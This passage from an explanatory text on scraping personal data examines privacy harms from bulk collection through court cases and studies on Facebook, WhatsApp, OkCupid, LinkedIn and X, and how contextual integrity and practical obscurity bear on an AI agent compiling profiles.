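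Twitter's letter had no visible effect on the scraping. The people in the photos, organisations supporting them and the regulators responsible for protecting them won every later restraint on Clearview, from the Illinois order to the rulings in Canada. They didn't have to wait for a platform to enforce its terms, because their claims concerned what Clearview had done with people's faces. But the remedies came late, and most did not get the photos back.

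Clearview could say that its own crawler respected scraping bans, but it also paid outside contractors for images, and their scrapers ignored the bans. According to the Upper Tribunal, Clearview's crawler skipped sites whose robots.txt files disallowed search engines. The contractors' scrapers each targeted a single site and ignored the file. A small club's website might have been safe as long as no contractor targeted it.

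Technical barriers worked better than stated rules. None of the scrapers tried to get past a password, so photos behind a login stayed out of the database unless somebody reposted them. Snapchat and TikTok photos also stayed largely out, but only by luck, because Clearview's scrapers had trouble with JavaScript, a programming language that some large platforms use to build their pages. That would not protect their users from an AI agent, which can open the same pages in an ordinary browser that runs JavaScript.

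## What harm does bulk collection do if the profiles were already public?

Bulk collection, which means gathering the data of many people at once rather than looking up one person, can change what strangers can do with the information on a public page. It did so at Facebook, WhatsApp and OkCupid, and each time somebody argued afterwards that the data had already been public. Clearview told the platforms that the photos it copied were public, and other scrapers of personal data have said much the same.

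### Facebook's contact import tool

Facebook's contact import tool let users upload their phone's address book to see which contacts had accounts. Between January 2018 and September 2019, unknown people used it to link phone numbers to their owners, according to the Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil VI ZR 10/24* (2024), a ruling by Germany's highest civil court. They entered random numbers, and whenever one matched an account, they copied the visible parts of the profile and stored them with the number. In April 2021 the resulting data on about 533 million users appeared on the open internet.

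The man who brought the German case had made his phone number visible only to himself. But he had left a separate setting, which controlled who could find his profile by searching for the number, at its default of "everyone". (Until May 2019, the strictest alternative was "friends".) The published file listed his hidden number alongside his name, gender and workplace, which were public.

In November 2022 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2022) fined Meta, Facebook's owner, €265 million. Meta had breached its duty to build data protection into its products and their default settings, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Irish Supervisory Authority announces decision in Facebook “Data Scraping” inquiry*. The fine is about 50 cents for each person in the file and did not compensate any of them.

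The German claimant sought at least €1,000 in compensation. A court in Bonn awarded him €250, but an appeal court in Cologne overturned the award. The Cologne judges reasoned that he had agreed to his name and gender being public. They also said he had not shown that he controlled his phone number beforehand, or that losing control of it had caused him any damage.

On November 18, 2024, the Bundesgerichtshof overturned most of that decision. It held that losing control of one's data, even briefly, can itself be damage under EU data protection law. The claimant must prove that he lost control, but not that anyone misused the data or that he suffered any further consequence. The judges also rejected the idea that he had little to lose because people routinely give out their phone numbers. They said that giving a number to chosen people carries a very different risk from having it permanently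 online next to one's name.

The ruling is narrower on the "already public" argument. The judges said that the Cologne court had never established what the claimant agreed to when he registered, so it couldn't conclude that he had validly consented to the publication of his name and gender. They did not say that public data always stays protected. They also assumed, without deciding, that Meta had broken the law, although they indicated that the "everyone" default probably did not comply. They sent the case back to Cologne and said they would have no objection to about €100 for the loss of control alone, a modest sum for one man that could become a large bill for a company with millions of users in the same file.

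### WhatsApp's 3.5 billion accounts

WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, had a similar weakness. The app has to tell new users which of their contacts already have it, and it set no effective limit on how many numbers one person could check. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this at the University of Vienna. The researchers generated 63 billion plausible mobile numbers and checked them from a single university server between December 2024 and April 2025, at more than 100 million an hour. They found about 3.5 billion accounts. An earlier study took 34 days to check 50.5 million American numbers, which would have taken the Vienna team about half an hour.

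About 57 percent of the accounts had a public profile photo, and 29 percent had public "about" text, in which some people mentioned their religion, sexual orientation or the drugs they sold. The team downloaded 77 million photos from the phone number range that includes the United States. Software detected a face in two-thirds of a random sample of 500,000. Someone with worse intentions could have used those photos to build a phone book searchable by face, much like Clearview's database but with phone numbers attached.

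For some people, simply having an account was sensitive. The team found 2.3 million accounts with Chinese numbers and 1.6 million in Myanmar, two countries that ban WhatsApp. Anyone who knew a person's number could already check whether that person used the app, but a government with the full list could find users it had no prior reason to suspect.

The study also found that 281 million of the 488 million valid phone numbers in the leaked Facebook file, or 58 percent, were still active on WhatsApp about six years after the scraping. (The paper's abstract gives the share as "nearly half", which doesn't match its own count.) The figure is a rough guide to how many records still lead to the right person, because some numbers will have passed to new owners and some people will have kept their number but left WhatsApp.

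The University of Vienna's *Forscherinnen entdecken große Sicherheitslücke in WhatsApp* quotes a WhatsApp vice-president, who said that the researchers had scraped "basic publicly available information" and that the company had found no evidence of malicious actors doing the same. That lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because the Vienna team made no effort to hide and nobody at Meta contacted them about their queries, which came from one address for months. The team had first warned Meta about missing limits in September 2024, and Meta closed one of their later reports as "not applicable". Meta engaged seriously at the end of August 2025, days before the team planned to publish.

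By early October 2025 WhatsApp had fixed the problem, partly by limiting how many different accounts one user can look up. It has also begun to limit how many profile photos one user can view, including photos that their owners made visible to "everyone". WhatsApp calls this information public, but it now treats collecting millions of photos differently from viewing one.

### The OkCupid dataset

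In May 2016 two Danish students, Emil Kirkegaard and Julius Bjerrekær, published data on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid. *Researchers Caused an Uproar By Publishing Data From 70,000 OkCupid Users* (Hackett, 2016) reported that the data included usernames, political views, drug use and intimate sexual details. The students had collected it with scraping software written with a third contributor, without asking OkCupid or its users for permission. OkCupid said they had violated its terms of service.

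When someone asked on Twitter whether he had tried to make the data anonymous, Kirkegaard replied, "No. Data is already public." Only some of it was. Anyone could find many users' photos, ages and sexual orientation through Google. But OkCupid also asked its members thousands of questions to help match them, and the students published the answers, which the site showed only to people who had logged in and answered the same question.

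They left out the photos and real names but kept the usernames. In an FAQ quoted in Retraction Watch's *Publicly available data on thousands of OkCupid users pulled over copyright claim* (2016), they said this was partly because they had forgotten to scrape the profile texts and wanted to be able to go back for them. A username is a good clue for re-identification (working out who an anonymous or pseudonymous person is) because many people use the same one on several sites. According to Hackett, Scott Weingart, a digital humanities specialist, estimated that putting names to over 10,000 of these users would take little effort, but Hackett's report includes no demonstration.

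The site hosting the dataset removed the user file after its own review. OkCupid filed a copyright claim that evening, and the host shut down the whole project page. The people described in the file couldn't make the same claim, because copyright protects only the owner of the material.

The removal came too late to contain the data. Markham, who taught digital ethics at Kirkegaard's university, wrote in *OKCupid data release fiasco* that many people had already downloaded the file and were sharing it in other forms. In July 2021 another uploader put 68,371 of the records back online, so a member who deleted her account the week of the scandal could still have had her answers on a public website five years later. By the students' own account, Denmark's data protection agency asked Kirkegaard questions but dropped the case in July 2017 without filing charges.

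### Contextual integrity

The ethicist Michael Zimmer (2016), in *Wired Editorial*, called the students' defence "an all-too-familiar refrain used to gloss over thorny ethical concerns". The defence assumes that information is either private or public, and that once it is public anyone may do anything with it. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, developed the best-known alternative, contextual integrity, in a 2004 article and her book *Privacy in Context* (2010). The theory holds that privacy is preserved when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared.

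Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, its subject, the type of information, and the conditions under which it passes from sender to recipient. Changing any one of these can break a norm. A patient expects her doctor to discuss her illness with a specialist but not with her employer, even though the illness is equally secret in both cases.

OkCupid let members read someone's answer about sex only after giving their own, so everyone who saw an answer had revealed something in return. The published dataset removed that condition and let a colleague, a landlord or a journalist read thousands of people's answers without giving any.

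Applied to the running club from earlier, where a user wants a spreadsheet of 400 members to invite to a race, the theory gives this comparison:

| Part of the flow | A runner posts her workouts | The agent builds the spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The runner | The agent, for its user |
| Recipient | Visitors to her profile, probably other runners for the most part | The user, and anyone the user sends the file to |
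| Subject | The runner | The same runner |
| Type of information | Workouts and personal details on her own page | Name, employer, usual route and running time in one row |
| Terms of transmission | Visitors look, and she can edit or delete | The user keeps a copy that she doesn't know about |

Everything except the subject has changed, but some changes are more troubling than others. Club members presumably expect race invitations from one another, and a list of names would hardly surprise them. Collecting their employers and routes is harder to justify, because inviting a woman to a race doesn't require knowing where she works or which path she takes. The problem is mostly the information the user asked for, and requesting fewer details would remove much of it.

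Nissenbaum treats a departure from existing norms as a reason for suspicion, but not as proof that the new practice is wrong. She then asks whether it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. This leaves room for new practices, but it also makes the theory's conclusions less certain. People in the same setting often disagree about the norms, as athletes did when HYROX tried to withdraw their race results from analytics sites. An agent that can see only a club's web pages can't settle such a disagreement, but it can notice when information shared among runners reaches a sales team, or when it moves from a page the runner controls to a file she doesn't know about.

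### Practical obscurity

Practical obscurity is the protection people have when information about them is accessible but hard to find and combine. The phrase comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). A CBS journalist and a press freedom group had asked the FBI for the criminal records of four members of a family. A state crime commission had linked the family's company to organised crime, and it had allegedly won defence contracts with a corrupt congressman's help. The FBI released the records of the three who had died and withheld those of the fourth.

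Much of such a record is public somewhere, because arrests and convictions are recorded at courthouses and police stations. The Court still ruled for the FBI. Justice Stevens wrote that there was a "vast difference" between scattered records that a diligent searcher might find and a computerised summary in one place. On this view, the effort of visiting all those courthouses had protected people, and a central file removed that protection without revealing anything new.

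The OkCupid students overlooked how much work it takes to copy profiles by hand. *FAQ about the OKCupid dataset* (Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær, 2016) says that the whole job "could be done by a chimp using copy/paste and a large spreadsheet". At one minute per profile, copying 68,371 of them would take 142 eight-hour days, and a minute is not long enough to copy the answers to hundreds of questions. Hardly anyone would do that out of curiosity. The work involved kept the members' answers safe from most people until the students collected them with software and gave away the dataset.

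Solove and Hartzog build on the same idea in *The Great Scrape*, arguing that scrapers have avoided a confrontation with privacy law by acting as if all publicly available data were free for the taking, and that public availability should not give them a "free pass". Besides the 1989 case, they cite the Supreme Court's recognition that drivers can have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their cars' location data, even though anyone on the street can watch a car go by. Unlike a neighbour's glimpse of one trip, a complete log of trips shows where the driver worships, which doctors she sees and where she spends the night.

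The 1989 case concerned what the government must release under a freedom of information law, and the location cases concern what it may collect without a warrant, so none of them prohibits a private party from scraping a dating site. But they do undermine the assumption that a person loses all privacy interest in a fact once others can observe it.

Solove and Hartzog also argue that a platform's promise to its users to vet its partners and control what they do with data means little if anyone can scrape the same data without being vetted. They compare this to leaving the back door open. They would treat scraping personal data as a form of surveillance, and make protection against it part of a platform's duty to keep data secure. The Facebook and WhatsApp cases support this, since in both a limit on the number of lookups would have made the collection far slower.

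### The argument for free reuse

Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær argue that people who publish something accept that strangers will read it. OkCupid warned members in its terms that everything they submitted "might potentially be publicly accessible". Members could also answer any question privately, and the two students could not see those answers, but most members did not use the option. Other people had scraped OkCupid for years with little fuss. The data firm hiQ relied on a similar point about public profiles in its long court fight with LinkedIn. On this view, adults may decide for themselves what to post, and it is patronising to tell them later that they didn't mean it.

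Much scraping also harms no one. A linguist who counts how often people use a word in public posts learns nothing worth knowing about any one of them. The Vienna study collected WhatsApp users' data without their consent, on a scale few criminals have matched, yet it benefited those users because it led Meta to close a gap that put all of them at risk. A rule against any reuse of public personal data would have forbidden that study too.

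Such a rule would also do wider damage, which is why even Solove and Hartzog oppose a blanket ban on scraping. Protecting obscurity can already hinder the press, and some of the people who most want their records to be hard to find have good reason to fear press scrutiny. In the 1989 case, it obstructed reporters and protected a member of a family whose company had allegedly bought political favours.

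The point about consent is the weakest of these because it assumes that the people in the data published it themselves, and often they did not. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images that researchers had assembled from the web to train AI models. They found credit card and passport numbers in it, and estimated that at least 136,000 of the images showed people's CVs. They also estimated that the software used to blur faces in the collection had missed at least 100 million. Few people choose to publish their passport number. Somebody else may have uploaded it, or the owner may have put it online by mistake.

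People may have published something only because they left a default setting unchanged. WhatsApp makes profile photos public by default, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Researchers find flaw exposing billions of phone numbers on WhatsApp*. Some of the 57 percent whose photos were visible surely wanted them to be, but it is unknown how many never opened the settings. OkCupid members had a clearer choice, since the site offered to keep each answer private. But members who declined agreed only to show the answer to other members who had also answered the question, not to have it released in a public file.

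The students partly conceded this with an analogy. A critic had compared the dataset to photographs taken in a swingers' club, and they answered that it was more like taking pictures in an ordinary pub, where nobody expects privacy. They therefore agreed that the setting matters and that photographing people in the club would be wrong. The disagreement is over which of the two a dating site resembles, and a site that asks its members about sex and shows the answers only to those who have also answered is not obviously like the pub.

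The points about harmless scraping and about research and the press are stronger, but they support a narrower freedom than the students claimed. Gegenhuber and colleagues published totals and percentages and deleted the individual records, while Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær published a row for each person, including the username. Most research needs only the totals. Journalists sometimes need the names, and then they should be able to explain why the public needs to know about those particular people. Solove and Hartzog propose roughly this compromise. They would require scrapers to have a legitimate basis, encourage scraping in the public interest and restrict harmful or risky uses.

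### Documented and inferred harms

How much of the harm is documented depends on what counts as harm. The Bundesgerichtshof held that losing control of one's data can count as harm. If it does, the publication of the Facebook file is itself evidence that people were harmed. Most of the evidence that people suffer further harm afterwards is indirect.

Exposure from bulk collection is well documented. Strangers could download names and phone numbers from Facebook and intimate answers from OkCupid, and in both cases the data remained available or useful for years. People can change a phone number with some trouble, but they can't change a birth date or take back an answer about their sexual history that thousands of strangers may already have.

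Fraud is plausible but unproven in these cases. The German claimant said he had received obvious scam attempts by text and email since the Facebook incident. The Cologne court dismissed this as boilerplate, and the Bundesgerichtshof ruled only that his account was specific enough to deserve a hearing. Gegenhuber and colleagues write that being in the Facebook file significantly raises a person's chance of scams and robocalls, but they did not measure the effect. Their suspicion is reasonable because most entries in the file also list details such as an employer, an email address or a birthday, and a caller who knows these details sounds convincing. A single victim can rarely show where a scammer got their number, so proof would require comparing the scam calls that people in the file receive with those that similar people outside it receive.

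The possible danger to WhatsApp users in China and Myanmar is also an inference. The Vienna team deleted its list, and there is no public evidence that either government compiled its own. The risk of OkCupid members being re-identified is an inference too, although re-identification has become much easier since 2016, and researchers have begun to test AI agents on such tasks.

Stalking is the gravest harm that people fear from scraped profiles, but none of these three incidents has a documented case of it. In the nearest well-known case, a man in New Hampshire paid an online investigation firm, Docusearch, in 1999 to find out where a young woman named Amy Boyer worked, then drove there and killed her. The firm had obtained the address through a phone call under a false pretext, so scraping played no part. But the murder shows that an ordinary fact, which Boyer's colleagues all knew, can be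 deadly if one particular person learns it.

Bulk collection would help a man who has not yet chosen a target. On the fitness site, he would have to open 400 profiles to find the women who run alone before dawn, but in the user's spreadsheet he could sort by running time. Bulk collection would add little to the danger from a man who already has a target and can see her profile, because he can read it there.

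## When does the privacy reason hold, and when does it serve the platform?

Platforms often justify scraping bans by saying that bulk collection can harm their members. This argument is convenient for a company that sells the same data or competes with the scraper, but it may still be true. American courts have considered it mostly in lawsuits between companies, where nobody represented the members separately.

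### Members who turned off notifications

LinkedIn cited its members' privacy in a dispute with hiQ Labs, a data company that copied names, job titles, work histories and skills from public LinkedIn profiles. hiQ sold employers two products. Skill Mapper summarised the skills of a workforce, and Keeper predicted which employees were most likely to be recruited away. In May 2017 LinkedIn told hiQ to stop, and hiQ sued. A federal court in California made LinkedIn restore hiQ's access while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that order in 2019 and again in Judge Berzon's opinion in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022).

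LinkedIn's main evidence was a setting called "Do Not Broadcast", which stops LinkedIn from notifying a member's connections when she edits her profile. More than 50 million of its 500 million members had used the setting at some point, as had about 20 percent of the active users who updated their profiles in the year to July 2017. According to LinkedIn, this showed that many members, including some with public profiles, did not want their employers to know they might be looking for a new job. An employer who found out might offer a bonus, but might also cut off the employee's access to sensitive information or fire her.

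The judges saw some merit in this but gave it little weight. LinkedIn had not shown why members chose the setting, and many may have wanted only to spare their contacts frequent notifications. Employers could look at a public profile at any time, and an employee who minded could hide hers. LinkedIn also told members in its privacy policy not to post anything they would not want to be public. The judges doubted that people with public profiles expected any privacy in them.

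The missing evidence was a weakness, and LinkedIn could have addressed it by asking a sample of members why they used "Do Not Broadcast". The point about employers is less convincing because it leaves out practical obscurity. A manager with 2,000 staff is unlikely to open all their profiles every week, but software can copy every profile weekly and flag any changes. The setting doesn't prevent this because it only controls LinkedIn's own notifications.

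LinkedIn's own products were evidence for both sides. Its Recruiter service let recruiters follow members without their knowledge and get alerts when those members changed their profiles. Berzon thought this undercut LinkedIn's claim that its members expected privacy. But she noted in a footnote that Recruiter sent no alerts about members who had chosen "Do Not Broadcast", so LinkedIn did respect the setting in that product. Subscribers to some of its paid services could also export names, employers, job titles and locations from public profiles, and Berzon mentioned no such exception for exports.

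hiQ seemed likely to go out of business without the profiles, and the court ruled that the members' uncertain privacy interests did not outweigh its survival. It also worried that "information monopolies" could arise if companies like LinkedIn were free to decide who may collect data that they do not own, already show to the public and use themselves. The ruling was provisional, however. hiQ only had to raise serious questions about its claims, so the court never finally decided how much privacy the members could expect.

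### The emails and the contract

LinkedIn's motives looked worse after its internal emails came out. In a later ruling, *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022), the Northern District of California described how LinkedIn had been developing Talent Insights, a product similar to hiQ's Skill Mapper. In April 2017 two members of the Talent Insights team attended hiQ's conference and shared their notes with colleagues. A senior marketing director asked about the company's policy on blocking "(soon-to-be) competitors" from scraping. The head of the team offered to push harder, although LinkedIn generally did not pursue people who scraped public profiles. The marketing director replied that she was all for "knocking out the competition", since it would make her job easier. LinkedIn sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter about a month later.

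But LinkedIn's ban was older than this rivalry. Its automatic defences blocked scrapers regardless of who they were, and hiQ was recording ban rates of 99 percent or more before LinkedIn sent its letter. The emails are therefore better evidence of why LinkedIn singled out hiQ than of why it banned scraping.

hiQ lost the argument over the contract. It had accepted LinkedIn's user agreement when it bought advertising and subscriptions, and the judge held that the agreement unambiguously prohibited its scraping. hiQ pointed out that the same agreement warned members that others could "see, copy and use" what they shared. The judge answered that warning members about copying does not give anyone permission to scrape. hiQ had also told its contractors to create fake LinkedIn accounts, which was a separate breach. He left it to a trial to decide whether LinkedIn had given up its right to object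 by tolerating hiQ's scraping for years.

The trial never took place. In December 2022 hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment, according to the National Law Review's *LinkedIn's Data Scraping Battle with hiQ Labs Ends with Proposed Judgment*. It also accepted a permanent order not to scrape LinkedIn in breach of the user agreement, whether logged in or not, as Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022) describes. hiQ had wound down its business in 2018, so it had little left to lose. LinkedIn won because hiQ had broken a contract, and it would have had the same claim if no member had objected to the scraping.

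### Platforms that sell the data

The social network X, formerly Twitter, forbids "scraping the Services in any form, for any purpose" without its written consent. In 2023 it sued Bright Data, a company that scrapes public web pages and sells both the results and scraping tools. Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California dismissed the complaint in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), partly because X does not own its users' posts.

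X's users own what they post and give X a non-exclusive licence, which lets X publish the posts but doesn't let it stop others from copying them. X tried to use its terms of service to stop them. Its claims about scraping and selling posts rested on state law, and Alsup held that they failed where they conflicted with federal copyright law, which gives authors the right to exclude others and lets anyone make fair use of their work.

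Alsup wrote that copyright law does not exist to protect privacy, so it should not block a claim like X's from a social media company that was protecting its users' privacy. X had not made a privacy claim. X complained in its brief that scraping interfered with its own sale of data through paid subscriptions, and Alsup concluded that X was happy to allow the copying "so long as it gets paid".

X then hired new lawyers and rewrote its complaint. It now said users were unlikely to know that Bright Data was scraping their posts, and that the posts lost X's privacy protections once they were copied. It also said it could not meet its obligations under California's privacy law because it could not make sure scrapers deleted users' data. X claimed to be careful about who bought its data, whereas Bright Data seemed willing to sell to anyone. In a second ruling in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, Alsup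 (2024) answered that these might be reasons to bring a privacy claim, but that X was "not remotely" bringing one. He did let X pursue claims about access to its servers. X alleged that scrapers used fake accounts and forced it to buy 10 to 20 percent more server capacity, costing over $100 million a year.

X added its privacy allegations six months after the judge told it that a privacy claim might survive, so they are weak evidence of its original motive. But the judge did not find the new allegations false. If a woman deletes a post on X and Bright Data keeps a copy, she has the same problem regardless of when X's lawyers raised it.

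On September 14, 2026, a trade association, two software developers and a subscriber filed the antitrust class action that Rijo reported, which accuses LinkedIn of making customers pay for an upgrade to keep profiles in their sales software. The plaintiffs allege that the upgrade sometimes required at least ten licences, so a team of three might have had to pay for ten. They also allege that LinkedIn used its contract terms, partner rules and detection of browser extensions to push out independent sales software.

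The developers would gain from a win, and no court has ruled on any of this. But if the claim about the upgrade is true, privacy does little to explain it, because a member's profile doesn't become more private when the salesperson reading it buys a more expensive subscription.

### Facebook and the advertising researchers

In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its advertising with Ad Observer, a browser extension that collected the adverts its volunteers saw. Facebook attributed the decision to its privacy programme under the 2019 FTC order. After critics questioned this, a spokesman said that the researchers had broken the rules of the privacy programme the order required, and that the order itself was not the reason (*U.S. FTC says Facebook misused privacy decree to shut down ad research*).

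The FTC objected publicly in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg. Levine, the acting head of its consumer protection bureau, wrote that the order allowed Facebook to make exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and that he hoped the company was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims". The U.S. Senate's *Letter to Facebook re NYU Ad Observatory* (2021) asked what evidence Facebook had that the research exposed people who had not consented. According to that letter, both the NYU team and independent researchers had confirmed that the extension collected nothing outside the frame of an advert.

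Facebook had good reason to be wary of tools that rely on volunteers' consent, since the Cambridge Analytica quiz app was one. But the quiz app collected data about the volunteers' friends. If Ad Observer collected only adverts, the people other than the volunteers in its data were mainly advertisers, who had paid for their adverts to be shown.

### Fake accounts and deleted posts

LinkedIn had a better case against ProAPIs, a company that sold data from LinkedIn pages. In *LinkedIn wins court order blocking mass scraping of user data*, Smalley (2026) reports that LinkedIn sued ProAPIs and its partner Netswift in October 2025. LinkedIn alleged that they created hundreds or thousands of fake accounts a day. It usually blocked each account within hours, but by then the account could have copied hundreds of profiles. If 1,000 accounts a day each copied 300 profiles, they would copy 300,000 profiles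 a day.

On September 17, 2026, a federal judge finalised an agreement that requires ProAPIs and Netswift to stop scraping LinkedIn, selling the data and using fake accounts. Law360's *LinkedIn Secures Ban On Sweeping Data Scraping Operations* adds that the order permanently bars both companies from the site and makes them destroy the data they obtained. ProAPIs says it does not offer tools to scrape LinkedIn and will never scrape the site. Because the companies settled, no court tested LinkedIn's allegations.

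The fake accounts make the privacy reason more convincing here. LinkedIn lets members show their profile information to everyone, only to people who have logged in, or to a narrower group. A scraper without an account sees what members have chosen to show the whole world, but one with a fake account also sees what they reserved for other members. LinkedIn's ban on fake accounts therefore protects a choice that its members made. (hiQ's contractors had used fake accounts too, but hiQ mainly scraped profiles that were open to everyone.)

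The order to destroy the data also gives members a protection that Clearview's Illinois settlement did not give the people in its photos. It may come too late for some members, because it binds ProAPIs and Netswift, whose customers may have kept copies of the data they bought. LinkedIn's head of litigation, Sarah Wight, celebrated the outcome with the words "Your profile is yours". That is more true of ProAPIs' use of a profile than of LinkedIn's, at least if LinkedIn's subscribers can still export members' details, as they could during the hiQ case.

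Reddit also claims that companies which license its data must honour users' deletions, while scrapers do not. Suppose a man writes about his divorce under his usual username and deletes the post a week later. A licensee would have to remove its copy, but a scraper could keep it indefinitely. The argument suits Reddit, because it charges for the licences. How much the deletion requirement helps the man depends on whether Reddit enforces it and on what the licensee has already done with the post. Deleting the post from a dataset does not remove it from a model trained on it.

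### Signs that a ban protects people

An agent can look for signs that a ban protects the people on the site, even though it cannot read the company's internal emails. On the running club's fitness site, it could check the terms of service, the help pages about privacy settings, and any terms for developers and paying customers.

One sign that the privacy reason holds is that the ban treats personal pages differently from others. X's ban covers a shop's announcements and a teenager's posts alike. Strava has a separate clause against harvesting information about identifiable people. LinkedIn's agreement contains both kinds of rule. One clause forbids copying the "profiles and information of others", and another forbids bots anywhere on the service. This sign is easy to check but weak, because a lawyer can easily add a sentence about members, and a company that cares about its members may still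 use a broad ban out of habit.

Whether the platform sells the same data is more informative, since a company that declines to sell it gives up revenue. The Ninth Circuit's worry about information monopolies is also less pressing when the platform does not exploit the data itself. A platform that sells the data may still have a genuine privacy reason for the ban if it vets its buyers or leaves out members who have objected, as LinkedIn did with Recruiter's alerts. An agent that finds the data for sale should check for conditions like these before it dismisses the ban.

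Members' settings are the most direct sign of whether the privacy reason holds, because they record what people on the site have chosen. If the fitness site lets runners hide their routes from anyone who is not logged in, and the agent would use its user's account to put those routes in a spreadsheet, the ban supports the runners' choice. If the runners could have hidden their routes but showed them to everyone, their settings give the ban less support, though many may never have changed the default. If the site offers no settings, the agent can't tell from this what the runners want. The ban may then be the only protection they have, as it was for the people in Clearview's photos who had no account.

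The last sign that the privacy reason holds is that the platform passes deletions on to everyone it allows to have the data. Its developer terms may require developers to delete what members delete. An agent can read those terms, but it usually can't find out whether developers comply. If a platform lets paying customers keep deleted profiles, it has little basis for objecting on its members' behalf when scrapers keep them too.

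These signs are only evidence about the ban. A volunteer who runs a small club's website may have written "no bots" in its terms without offering privacy settings or thinking about deletions, but a spreadsheet of the members' home addresses would still be dangerous.

### Why motives are usually mixed

LinkedIn combined its members' interests with its own when it told the court in the hiQ case that scraping threatened their privacy and therefore the goodwill it had built up with them. A professional network needs members to keep posting about their careers, so it has a commercial reason to care whether they feel exposed. It also profits when rivals cannot copy what they post. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, has described regulators urging platforms to prevent scraping, which gives platforms another motive. One ban can serve all of these purposes, and the people who enforce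 it may never need to decide which matters most.

A company's sincerity about privacy is therefore a poor test of its ban. Facebook may have sincerely feared another Cambridge Analytica when it shut out the NYU researchers, but if their extension collected only adverts, the decision protected almost nobody. LinkedIn may have wanted to clear the way for Talent Insights, but an employee who quietly updated her profile before looking for work was still better off if Keeper could not use the update to warn her employer.

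A platform's self-interest can strengthen privacy protection, because stopping scrapers is expensive and few companies would pay for it if they had nothing to gain. At the time of the hiQ appeal, LinkedIn was blocking about 95 million automated scraping attempts a day, which no member could have done alone.

The drawback for members is that the company decides whom to keep out. Blocking hiQ would stop its Keeper product from using the employee's profile, but LinkedIn could still sell recruiters an alert about her latest profile change unless she had turned on the "Do Not Broadcast" setting.

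## What does the law require of the platform, the scraper and the agent's user?

In many countries, a site that hosts people's profiles has a legal duty to protect them from scrapers, and scrapers have duties to the people whose data they take. Much less law applies to a private person who sends an AI agent to collect profiles, because European law exempts purely personal activities and American state privacy laws mostly cover businesses.

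### The platform's duty to its users

In August 2023, twelve privacy regulators, including those of Britain, Canada, Australia and Mexico, published a *Joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2023) and sent it to the companies behind YouTube, TikTok, Facebook, LinkedIn, Weibo and X. They wrote that personal information on a public page is still subject to privacy law in most countries, and that the site hosting it has to protect it from unlawful scraping. In many countries, a mass scraping incident can count as a data breach that the site must report, even if the scraper took only what any visitor could see.

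The regulators recommend that a site combine several protections. It should cap how many profiles one account can visit in an hour or a day, watch for new accounts that look up other users unusually fast, and use CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out bots). It should also take legal action where appropriate, by sending cease-and-desist letters, demanding deletion of scraped data and enforcing terms that prohibit scraping. A ban in the terms of service can therefore be one way a company meets a duty to its users. The statement is not itself a law, but the regulators noted that many of its recommendations are explicit legal requirements in particular countries.

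In a follow-up statement in October 2024 on scraping that platforms permit, the regulators said that a contract between a platform and a scraper does not by itself make the scraping lawful, and that the platform should check whether the scraper keeps to the terms. By that standard, a platform that bans scraping but sells licences for the same data also has a duty to supervise the buyers.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, went further in December 2025 in a case about a false advertisement. Its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), gives the facts. In August 2018, somebody posted an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and used her photographs and phone number without her consent. The marketplace's operator, Russmedia, removed the advertisement within an hour of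 her request, but other websites had already copied it and kept it up. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court reversed the award because it regarded Russmedia as a mere host.

The Court of Justice held that Russmedia was responsible for the personal data in the advertisement, even though a user had written it. Before publishing an advertisement, an operator in this position must identify whether it contains sensitive data and, if so, check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. The operator must also "endeavour to prevent" other sites from copying such advertisements and publishing them unlawfully. Taking the page down quickly had not helped the woman, so a duty limited to the operator's own page would have left her with the same problem.

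The Court required technical and organisational security measures, and a ban in the terms of service would be unlikely to have stopped whoever copied the advertisement. The ruling concerned sensitive data on a marketplace, and Woods (2025), a law professor, notes that some commentators have questioned how far it applies elsewhere. A runner's usual finishing time is not legally sensitive data, and a fitness site does not sell advertisements for its members. Still, the Irish fine over Facebook's contact import tool shows that the duty to protect users from scrapers can also cover names and phone numbers.

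An agent reading a ban usually can't tell whether the platform wrote it to meet a legal duty. Any such duty falls on the platform, so an agent that ignores the ban doesn't breach that duty. But if the law requires the fitness site to protect its runners from bulk copying, an agent that works around the site's measures deprives the runners of protection they are entitled to.

### What European law asks of the scraper

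The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to a scraper as soon as it collects information about identifiable people. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, explained how the law applies in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, published in July 2026. The guidelines are a consultation draft about collecting training data, so they cover AI agents only by analogy, but the GDPR provisions discussed in them apply to any company that scrapes personal data.

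Suppose the user who wants the spreadsheet of 400 runners is a company that sells places in a race. It needs a legal basis for collecting their data. The runners have not consented, and the EDPB says that putting something on a public page is not consent to scraping. (Nor is the absence of a robots.txt file.) The company would probably rely on its "legitimate interest", which involves three conditions:

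1. It must have a lawful, specific and real interest. Advertising a race probably qualifies.
2. It must need the data for that purpose, and have no equally effective way that intrudes less. Names and contact details might pass, but employers and usual routes would not.
3. The runners' interests and rights must not outweigh the company's interest. This depends partly on what the runners could reasonably expect.

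A scraping ban matters most to the third condition. In the EDPB's examples, someone who uploads data to an open platform that has no ban and tells its users about possible scraping can reasonably expect AI developers to scrape it. They can't be expected to anticipate this if the platform blocks bots and expressly rules out such scraping. The ban has legal weight here, even though the scraper never agreed to it, because it affects what people on the site expect.

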